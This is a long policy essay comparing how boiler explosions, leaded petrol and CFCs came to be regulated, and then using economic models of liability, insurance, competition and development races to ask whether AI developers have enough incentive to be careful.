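In the mid-1850s the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester mill owners set up an association whose inspectors examined its members' boilers. Within a few years a Manchester company was selling inspection together with insurance. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began doing the same in 1866, twelve years after an explosion at a railway-car works in Hartford killed about 20 people.

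Inspecting boilers made business sense for insurers because a good inspection saved them more than it cost. Suppose one boiler in 400 explodes each year and the policy pays $10,000 for the ruined building. The insurer expects to pay out $25 a year per boiler. If inspections cost $8 and prevent four explosions in five, the expected payout falls to $5, and the insurer comes out $12 ahead. The inspections also protect workers, even if the insurer doesn't care about them and the policy pays nothing for their deaths, because an explosion that would kill them would also wreck the factory. But the insurer would refuse to pay $21 for the same inspection, however many lives it saved, because it would reduce the expected payout by only $20.

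An inspection is a safeguard, but no government planned this one. Insurers and their customers arrived at it because it paid.

The best evidence that private inspection worked comes from Britain. Boiler explosions there killed roughly 70 people a year in the 1860s and 1870s but only about 30 a year by the end of the century, even though the number of boilers grew and Parliament did not make regular inspection of factory boilers compulsory until 1901. Private inspection was probably responsible for much of the decline, but an 1882 law also helped by having officials investigate each explosion, publish their findings and sometimes charge the owner for the inquiry. The Manchester association reported very few explosions among the boilers it had inspected, but careful owners were more likely to join, so its record overstates the effect of inspection.

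American factories did worse. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the United States in the 1880s. Insurers did not inspect uninsured boilers, and inspectors could not detect some defects. In March 1905 a boiler shot through the roof of a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the collapse and fire killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack hidden between two overlapping plates, where nobody could have seen it. Preventing such cracks requires a different joint, so safety rules have to cover how boilers are built as well as how they are inspected.

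Massachusetts created a board to write boiler rules in 1907, and Ohio followed in 1911. Boilermakers then faced the possibility of different rules in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private professional body, appointed a committee in 1911 and issued a single code in 1915. Manufacturers wanted the code, but boiler owners could ignore it until a state or city made it law, as nearly every state eventually did. Explosions became rare over the following decades, even though boilers ran at far higher pressures.

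Private correction therefore worked for boilers, with two large qualifications. Private inspection began about half a century after the danger was clear, and the code applied to careless owners only because legislatures made it binding.

### A gift from God

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel burns at the wrong moment. Engines that didn't knock could be more powerful and use less fuel. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

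People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned in October 1922 that exhaust fumes might become a serious threat to health. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died, and about 35 others suffered severe symptoms. Other men died around the same time at plants in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to show it was safe, although he had taken time off the previous year to recover from lead poisoning.

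Social pressure came quickly. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, and New York City and several other places banned sales. In spring 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had founded to sell the additive, took it off the market. At a federal conference on 20 May 1925, an Ethyl executive called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had already predicted that lead poisoning would build up so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

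The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to study leaded petrol. It examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use over a longer time might have different results, and it asked for publicly funded research to continue. Sales resumed, but the government never funded the research.

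Social pressure had corrected one of the two harms, the poisoning of workers. The companies made their plants much safer because they couldn't hide that workers had died screaming in hospital. The committee's report removed the pressure to do anything about the other harm, the public's exposure to lead.

### Forty years of research by one side

Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont, which manufactured the additive, paid for most of the research that followed. Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical adviser, ran it. He argued that lead is natural in the human body and does no harm below a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health officials now regard 3.5 micrograms per decilitre as high for a child.

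Kehoe's studies had some value, because he carefully measured how people take in and excrete lead. But he insisted that critics prove harm, and hardly anyone else had the money to look for it. The market did not help either. Boulton and Watt had been free to publicise Trevithick's explosion, but in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a refiner to stop telling customers that leaded petrol was dangerous.

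The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who needed to measure tiny amounts of lead to work out the age of the Earth. He found that lead from the modern world contaminated everything in his laboratory, and once he had learned to keep it out, he could measure natural levels. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as was natural. Kehoe had been treating levels that were normal in an industrial society as natural. Patterson and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's snow had risen enormously since ancient times, climbing steeply after 1940.

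Patterson lost funding from the American Petroleum Institute and a contract with the Public Health Service, but he could carry on because he had other funders, including the Atomic Energy Commission. His discovery depended a good deal on luck, since he had been measuring the age of meteorites and nobody had planned for that work to become a check on the lead industry.

### Removing the lead

Efforts to reduce smog first got lead out of American petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut other pollutants, and the catalytic converters they chose stopped working if the fuel contained lead. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to sell it from July 1974. For health reasons, the EPA had also announced limits on lead in the rest of the supply. Ethyl challenged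 these limits in court and lost.

The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the use of leaded petrol. This helped persuade the EPA to cut the amount of lead allowed in petrol by about 90% in 1985 and 1986. The agency expected the cut to cost refiners less than $600 million a year, or roughly half a cent for every gallon of petrol Americans bought. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

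Other countries took longer. The British company Innospec, which made the additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the conference in Washington and 98 years after the first sale. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

In *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022), Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated how many IQ points Americans had lost to childhood lead exposure. They used national surveys that have measured lead in blood since 1976. For people born before the surveys, they estimated childhood levels from the amount of leaded petrol in use at the time. They converted blood lead to IQ loss using a curve from earlier studies that had followed children as they grew up, then multiplied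 by the number of people born in each year. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points in total, an average of 2.6 each, and that those born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of nearly 6.

A loss of 2.6 IQ points is too small for anyone to notice in one child, but it matters across a population. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone loses 2.6 points, that share rises to about 3.4%. In a country of 320 million, that is about 3.6 million more people who would probably struggle to live independently.

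The 824 million lost IQ points include the effects of lead from paint and water pipes, because a blood test can't tell where the lead came from. The figures for people born in the 1940s and 1950s also depend heavily on the assumption that petrol and blood lead were linked in the same way before the surveys began. The true number could easily be much lower, but the failure would still be enormous, and people now in their fifties and sixties can't regain the points they lost.

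### The warning about CFCs

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs around 1930. CFCs made homes safer by replacing refrigerator gases that were poisonous or flammable. They seemed harmless because they hardly react with anything near the ground, but this also lets them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains that ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone repeatedly without being used up.

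Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described this process in *Nature* in June 1974. Their warning was theoretical, since nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but people acted on it surprisingly fast. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The household-products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. The federal government banned them in most spray cans in 1978, after much of the market had already disappeared.

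Consumers' move away from CFC aerosols is the best example in any of the three histories of customers correcting a harm to outsiders. The standard theory of externalities would not predict it, since one person's deodorant has no measurable effect on the ozone layer. The change also cost very little, because consumers could switch to a roll-on or a pump, and manufacturers could use hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper than CFCs. Refrigerators also used CFCs, but almost nobody gave one up.

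World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, then rose back to near its 1974 peak by the mid-1980s as sales for cooling, making foam and cleaning electronics grew. Most European countries had done little about aerosols. The boycott had usefully delayed the problem by about a decade but hadn't solved it.

Manufacturers fought regulation throughout. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed a danger to health. It largely gave up looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and the substitutes looked expensive. The scientific case for regulation appeared to be weakening. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the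 figure to between 2% and 4%.

Then in May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was collapsing every spring, which no model had predicted. NASA's satellite record confirms the rapid decline. Its lowest reading fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone) in 1979 to 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985.

DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986. It had more reason than most firms to expect to sell the replacements, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. Its support may still have been sincere, but in March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify a complete halt to production. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

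### The treaty

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, gave poorer countries more time, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The EPA had estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those estimates, the United States had good reason to sign even if it considered only its own interests.

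The 1987 treaty wasn't strong enough. In *Estimates of Ozone Depletion and Skin Cancer Incidence* (1996), Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated that skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe would have quadrupled by 2100 without any limits, and doubled under the original treaty. But the treaty let governments tighten it as evidence arrived, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 1996. Under those rules, Slaper and colleagues expected skin cancer rates to peak around 2060, at almost 10% above what they would have been without ozone depletion.

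The peak comes late because cancers take decades to develop and the gases take decades to disappear. One common CFC stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average. If everyone had stopped releasing it in 1987, about 61% of the amount then in the air would still be there in 2037.

The last full UN assessment of the ozone layer dates from 2022. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, it projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stayed in place. NASA puts the Antarctic recovery later, in the 2070s. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

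The size of the ozone hole in a single year doesn't show whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurement. An unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica explains most of the difference. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the banned chemicals as in 2000. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) separates the treaty's effect from the weather by comparing the pattern of recovery across months and altitudes with what models predict from falling chlorine. The match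 was too close for natural variation to be a likely explanation.

In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Newman and his co-authors also modelled a world in which CFC production grew by 3% a year without limits. In their simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, when the midday sun in a city like Washington would burn skin in about five minutes. The New Zealand scientist Laura Revell says in UNIAN's *Озоновий шар відновлюється* (2025) that emissions at the rate of the 1970s and 1980s would have nearly destroyed the ozone layer by the middle of the century. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the model, in which a third of the ozone remained in 2065 even though production had kept growing.

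Either outcome would have been terrible, but the model compares the treaty with a world in which nobody acted. Without a treaty, some governments would surely have acted as sunburn and crop damage got worse. But they would have acted late, and the gases already in the air would have gone on destroying ozone for decades.

Enforcement has needed constant attention. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, counts 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances as phased out. But in 2018 scientists found that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions later fell. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because its negotiators assumed that very little would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the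 Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that emissions of these chemicals are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay recovery by up to ten years.

Hydrofluorocarbons, one replacement for CFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to reduce them until 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this agreement will avoid between 0.3 and 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

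The world was also lucky that industry had built its products on chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that if industry had used bromine, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it. The same response from consumers, companies and governments could then have come too late.

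### The delays compared

| | Steam boilers | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Fatal explosions, from 1803 in Britain and 1816 on American steamboats | A health official in 1922, then workers' deaths in 1924 | A scientific paper in 1974 |
| Who bore the harm | Passengers, workers and owners | Plant workers, then nearly everyone, above all children | Everyone, including people not yet born |
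| Who acted first | Makers and Congress, then insurers | Cities that banned it, until a federal committee cleared it | Customers and a few companies |
| First effective binding rules | 1852 for American passenger boats, 1901 for British factories, 1907 in Massachusetts | The 1970s in the United States | 1978 for American aerosols, 1987 worldwide |
| Delay from warning to rule | 36 years for American boats, almost a century for British factories | About 50 years | 4 years for aerosols, 13 for the treaty |
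| What remained | Thousands of dead | Up to 824 million lost IQ points in the United States alone | Thin ozone until between 2040 and the 2070s, and extra skin cancers |

Harm can last a long time even when the delay in making rules is short. Of the three cases, the CFC treaty came soonest after the warning, but the damage from CFCs will continue until about a century after that warning.

### Why lead took so long

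Damage from boilers was easier to see than damage from lead, which must explain part of the difference in how people responded to them. A boiler explosion left wreckage and identifiable victims on a known date, whereas parents couldn't tell that their child had lost a few IQ points because they had nothing to compare her with. But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because CFCs had done no visible damage in 1974 and people still responded within a year. Satellite pictures of the ozone hole probably helped later on.

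Leaded petrol itself offers the best evidence that identifiable victims matter. Sales stopped and the plants became safer after it killed workers who could be named, but the response took half a century when it did slight harm to each of millions of people. The companies, the chemical and the years were the same and only the victims differed, so this is a better comparison than any between lead and boilers. Germany's coal deaths fit the same pattern.

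Control of research seems at least as important. Ethyl and its partners paid for nearly all the research on lead and health for about forty years. CFC manufacturers also paid for research, some of it good, but NASA, universities and the British Antarctic Survey had their own instruments and budgets. An industry that funds all the research, rather than just some of it, can decide what goes unstudied as well as dispute the results.

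How much people resisted change depended on the substitutes available. Boiler owners could switch to a safer design and still get steam. Customers could give up aerosols at no expense, and DuPont expected to profit from replacements for CFCs. Ethyl had no such prospect because its main product was the lead additive. General Motors had known in the 1920s that alcohol also prevented engine knock, but fuel needed much more of it, and the company could not have controlled it with a patent as it did lead. Refiners later learned to make good petrol without lead or alcohol. General Motors, by then a former part-owner of Ethyl, turned against lead once the additive threatened its plans to sell cars with catalytic converters.

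Boiler dangers were also easier to correct because an explosion hurt the owner as well as the workers, so an insurer could save money by preventing one. Sellers of leaded petrol didn't lose buildings because of it, so no insurer had a reason to send an inspector.

### What three cases cannot prove

These four explanations are plausible, but three technologies are too few to distinguish between them or to rule out a simpler one. American limits on lead and the ban on CFC aerosols came within about five years of each other, soon after the EPA was created in 1970. Perhaps the response to CFCs was fast mainly because the warning came in 1974, when there was an agency to act on it, and the response to lead was slow because the warning came in 1922. The cases also overlap in the companies involved and even in an inventor, so they are less independent than they look.

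Asbestos also fits the explanations poorly. British factory inspectors described its dangers in 1898, and its victims included workers whom doctors could identify and X-ray, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999.

The three delays also can't be averaged into a forecast for the next technology. Historians write about harms that somebody eventually noticed, and leaving out the unnoticed ones makes correction look more dependable than it is. Famous cases may also mislead in the other direction, because they leave out warnings that were wrong. In *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that didn't exist. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it. Because critics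 chose the cases, four in 88 isn't the rate at which warnings in general turn out to be false. Calculating that rate would require a list of every serious warning made about a new technology, including the forgotten ones.

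## Whether developers gain by being careful

An AI developer's reasons to be careful depend on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. Boiler insurers paid for inspections because explosions cost them money, but Ethyl never had to pay for the IQ points that children lost to leaded gasoline. Courts can make a developer pay damages, and it can lose revenue when customers leave. Competition can strengthen or weaken these pressures, because a careful company may win customers from its rivals or fall behind them.

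### When paying afterwards is enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983), an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two ways of making firms careful: letting victims sue after an accident, and setting rules in advance. Two of his four considerations favour liability. Firms usually know more than officials about the dangers of their own work, and liability usually costs less to administer, because courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit every firm. The other two favour rules. A firm may not own enough to pay for the harm, and its victims may never sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to the firm or because each has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

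Liability is enough to make firms careful when they understand the danger, own enough to pay for the worst accident and can expect their victims to sue. A travel agency whose chatbot misstates the refund policy meets these conditions fairly well, but a developer whose model helps a stranger make a virus probably doesn't.

Shavell made the argument exact in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm that spends *x* on care has a chance *p*(*x*) of causing an accident, and the chance falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *h*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

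*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

A firm that owns *y* and has a chance *q* of facing a lawsuit after an accident instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the firm's assets. The two agree only if victims always sue and the firm can pay in full. The regulator in the model has a different weakness. It can't tell how much harm each firm might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

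Suppose a firm that spends $*x* million on care reduces its chance of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). Half of the firms in an industry would each do $4 million of harm in an accident, and the other half would each do $196 million. Dollar figures below are in millions.

| Arrangement | Safer firms spend on care | More dangerous firms spend on care | Average cost of care and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
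| Victims always sue and firms can pay | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| A quarter of accidents lead to a lawsuit | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| A quarter lead to a lawsuit, and each firm owns only 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One standard for all, without lawsuits | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| A standard of 1, and a quarter of accidents lead to a lawsuit | 1 | 6 | 18.5 |

Nothing can improve on the result in the first row. When only a quarter of accidents lead to a lawsuit, liability and rules do equally badly, and combining them does slightly better than using either alone. In the combination, a low standard makes the safer firms take some care, and fear of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous firms do more than the standard requires. But if firms own almost nothing, lawsuits have no effect, and only the strict standard helps.

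Shavell concluded that the best policy usually combines liability with rules that are less strict than they would need to be without it. This supports Amodei and Khan, who both want tests as well as liability. Shavell also considered cases where a regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't. Rules can then correct firms that underestimate it. Developers know their own models best, but an agency that tested every company's models might notice a danger that each company had missed.

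### A firm with $10 billion to lose

Suppose an AI developer owns $10 billion and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost $500 billion. A precaution costing $1 billion would halve that chance. Society's expected loss would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than it owns. Its own expected loss would fall only from $100 million to $50 million, so it declines to spend $1 billion to save $50 million.

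Stricter liability would not change the developer's decision, because a court could collect only $10 billion from it, whether the award was $50 billion or $500 billion. The developer would buy the precaution only if it had at least $200 billion to lose. Alphabet and Microsoft are worth far more than that, so there is good reason to expect more care from them than from a startup, other things being equal. Their shareholders would have a reason to avoid the accident even if the victims received nothing, because the share price would collapse.

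A large company can limit its liability by moving dangerous work into a small one. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) provides direct evidence that firms take less care when bankruptcy protects them. It studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to arrange a bond, a kind of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the producer can't. Many of the smallest producers left the industry, and those that left tended to have poor environmental records. The small producers that stayed did less damage than before. The largest, which had never expected to escape their debts through bankruptcy, kept producing about as much.

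The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another way around the limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a minor accident shows that a developer was also risking a catastrophe, he wants the court to add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose the developer above also has a 50% chance of a minor accident, after which a court would take the whole $10 billion. Its expected loss from minor accidents is $5 billion, the same as society's expected loss from the catastrophe. If the precaution halves both risks, it saves the developer about $2.5 billion, so the developer buys it.

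The idea is ingenious, but the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The developer might also find a cheaper precaution that prevents minor accidents without making the catastrophe less likely.

### What insurers would cover

Governments could also require insurance, as Texas did. If the developer had to insure against the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $5 billion. An insurer that could check that the developer had taken the precaution would reduce the premium to $2.5 billion, so the developer would spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $2.5 billion.

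But no insurer could honour that policy. Swiss Re, one of the largest companies that insure other insurers, estimated the world's insured losses from natural catastrophes in 2024 at $137 billion. A smaller policy gives the insurer less reason to insist on care. If its payout is capped at $300 million, halving a 1% risk saves it only $1.5 million on average.

Some insurers were willing to cover ordinary AI mistakes. In spring 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy, offered by the startup Armilla, that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. In July, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched with a plan to sell safety standards, audits and insurance together.

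Other insurers sought to limit their cover for AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In October 2025, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering using investors' money to settle claims.

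Insurers particularly fear many losses at the same time. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never have more than 130. If all the companies use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer will usually have no claims, but has a 1% chance each year of 10,000 claims totaling $10 billion. The expected annual loss is $100 million in both cases, but insurers can manage only the first. A broker at Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company but not thousands of losses from a single mistake.

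In the 1950s, private insurers offered American reactor operators no more than $60 million of cover, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the operators' liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance. The act made it possible to build reactors, but it also meant operators would not have to pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The government relied on licences and inspections to make them careful.

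### Safety as a way to win business

Even without lawsuits, a company can gain from being careful if mistakes drive customers away. Tsoy models one AI developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies. AI reduces the firms' costs, but they pay for its mistakes. Safety training makes mistakes rarer, with diminishing returns. The developer first decides how much of this training to pay for, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can then add training of their own.

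In this model, firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that makes fewer mistakes can take business from the others, and it counts that business as a gain, although the industry gains nothing from the transfer. Suppose there are four firms, their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the training halves the avoidable mistakes. Under Tsoy's formulas, if the firms do most of the training themselves, they will do about 41% more of it than would maximise industry profit.

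That may still not be enough. In the same example, the firms do about 6% less training than would be best for firms and customers together. Even this standard counts only what customers gain from buying the product and leaves out injuries the firms don't pay for.

The developer may invest too little in training because every firm benefits but the developer collects only part of that benefit. Suppose a round of training would cost 30 and be worth 10 to each of five firms. If the developer can collect 40% of the gains through its fees, it would earn only 20, so it will skip the training. The firms would be better off paying the whole 30 between them, but they won't arrange this by negotiating their fees separately.

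More competition between the firms can reduce total safety training, because it lowers their profits and so the value of preventing mistakes. Minimum safety standards don't have this effect in the model, though very strict ones could make the firms give up AI or the developer leave the market.

Tsoy also finds that dividing a fixed liability differently between the developer and the firms wouldn't change how safe the model is, because a developer that had to pay more would charge higher fees. Legislators may therefore not need to worry as much about which of them pays, as long as both can afford to. The division matters a great deal if either could go bankrupt.

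Competition can also affect when companies release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies release AI too early when going first brings an advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a company may also wait so that its rivals run into the problems first. Too few companies then enter the market, which would be especially bad if, as Gans argues, people can learn about some harms only through use.

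### A race with one prize

Tsoy's firms compete for repeat customers, whereas developers racing to build the first system of some kind may compete for one very large prize. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which each team either takes precautions or skips them to go faster. A team that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, teams copy whichever approach has done better.

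Suppose the prize is worth 100, a reckless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and recklessness carries a 50% risk of disaster. If the prize is soon enough and large enough for other income and costs not to matter, each team's average payoff, adjusted for how long the race takes, is:

| | The rival is careful | The rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 50 | 0 |
| Reckless team | 75 | 37.5 |

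Whatever the rival does, being reckless pays better. Yet two careful teams get 50 each, while two reckless ones get only 37.5.

Let *s* be the speed of a reckless team compared with a careful one, and *p* the risk of disaster. Two careful teams do better than two reckless ones if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

but care spreads through the population of teams only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make teams careful without any rules. Below 33%, reckless teams do better on average, so a rule requiring care would make them worse off. Regulation helps only between the two thresholds, where teams would benefit if all were careful but won't be careful without rules.

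Adding more teams widens this middle range and leaves no level of risk at which most teams are careful on their own, because a reckless team is more likely to win. If the prize is a long way off, steady income matters more than speed. Teams in the middle range are then more cautious than is best for them, so regulators should encourage them to take more risks instead of fewer.

A major limitation of these results is that Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the racers' average payoff. They also tried versions in which a disaster hurts the other racers, but none that counts harm to the public. Suppose the risk is 30%, just inside the range where regulation does harm by their measure. Two reckless teams get 52.5 each, which is 5 more in total than if they had taken precautions. If a disaster at either team also did 10 units of harm to the public, the expected public harm would be 6.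 That exceeds the teams' gain, so a rule requiring care would be worthwhile.

The model also gives a careful team nothing when its reckless rival has a disaster. In a real race, the careful team might win instead. If it did, being careful against a reckless rival would be worth 50, more than the 37.5 from being reckless too, so at least one team would have a reason to stay careful. This would make the race less dangerous only if the careful team survived the disaster.

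There is a little experimental evidence on behaviour in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on what their opponent did, whether they were ahead or behind, and how the first round went. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so the patterns could be partly due to chance. The game was also short, and players risked only their own winnings. But if people do take more risks when they fall behind, a company that follows a safety policy while leading may drop it after a rival overtakes it.

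### Paying inspectors to stay alert

Someone would have to enforce any rules on the race. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) extend the race model in *Both Eyes Open* to study how governments should pay private regulators, such as the licensed evaluators in Amodei's plan.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails in the model, even though it rewards only those who are good at the job, because companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave. Suppose good inspection tools cost a regulator 1 and catch 60% of unsafe companies, while a regulator without them catches none. A company facing a regulator with good tools behaves safely, so the regulator earns no bounty and loses the 1 it spent. The regulator does better by not buying the tools, and the company then goes back to being unsafe.

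Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and taking the money back if they miss something unsafe that they should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator with good tools keeps the payment because the company behaves safely, and earns 0.2 after buying the tools. A regulator without them earns nothing, because the company behaves unsafely and the government takes back the payment. Regulators therefore have a reason to buy the tools even though they rarely catch anyone.

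The system isn't perfect, even in theory. After a long period of good behaviour, some regulators become complacent and unsafe companies return. If the payment is too generous, regulators inspect even harmless projects and slow them down.

The most serious problem is that the government has to find out what the private regulators missed. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers could do this by repeating some of the pollution readings. With a frontier AI model, the government may have no second test that is more reliable than the first, and might discover the regulator's mistake only after an accident. Private regulators can therefore add to a government's expertise, but they can't replace it.

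### Racing toward an expected loss

Han's reckless teams mostly endanger themselves, but the companies in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) endanger everyone. They compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe.

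When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the company that succeeds.

A company can do better by joining a dangerous race to build AGI than by staying out, because staying out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe. Suppose the winner gains 100 if AGI goes well, and every company loses 150 if it goes badly, including those that didn't take part. If a company stays out, its rivals will build AGI anyway, with a 50% chance of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 75. If it joins, suppose the chance of catastrophe rises to 51% and it has a one in ten chance of winning. It then expects to lose 76.5 from catastrophe and gain 4.9 from the prize, a net loss of 71.6,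 which is slightly better than staying out. Every company would still be better off if nobody raced. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda gives the companies' reason for racing as "Because other firms are racing."

AI executives may warn about a technology while building it because they want rules that bind everyone, which would let them be careful without falling behind. This explanation is less cynical than the suspicion that they want to keep newcomers out, but it doesn't rule that suspicion out.

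In the model, companies also have a reason to slow down even without a law. If one company can credibly commit to being slower and safer, its rivals feel less pressure to be fast and should slow down too. This contradicts the common argument that a company that slows down only hands the lead to a rival. But an announced delay may not have this effect if outsiders can't check it. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also reduce the pressure on companies to be fast.

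Some policies that seem cautious could backfire. In the model, when there are few companies, giving each more resources makes AGI arrive sooner and also makes it safer, so restricting their computing power could make it more dangerous. When there are many companies, extra resources increase the risk. The model also counts against Khan's proposal to break up large AI companies, at least as far as this one danger is concerned, but it has much less bearing on the political power that worries her.

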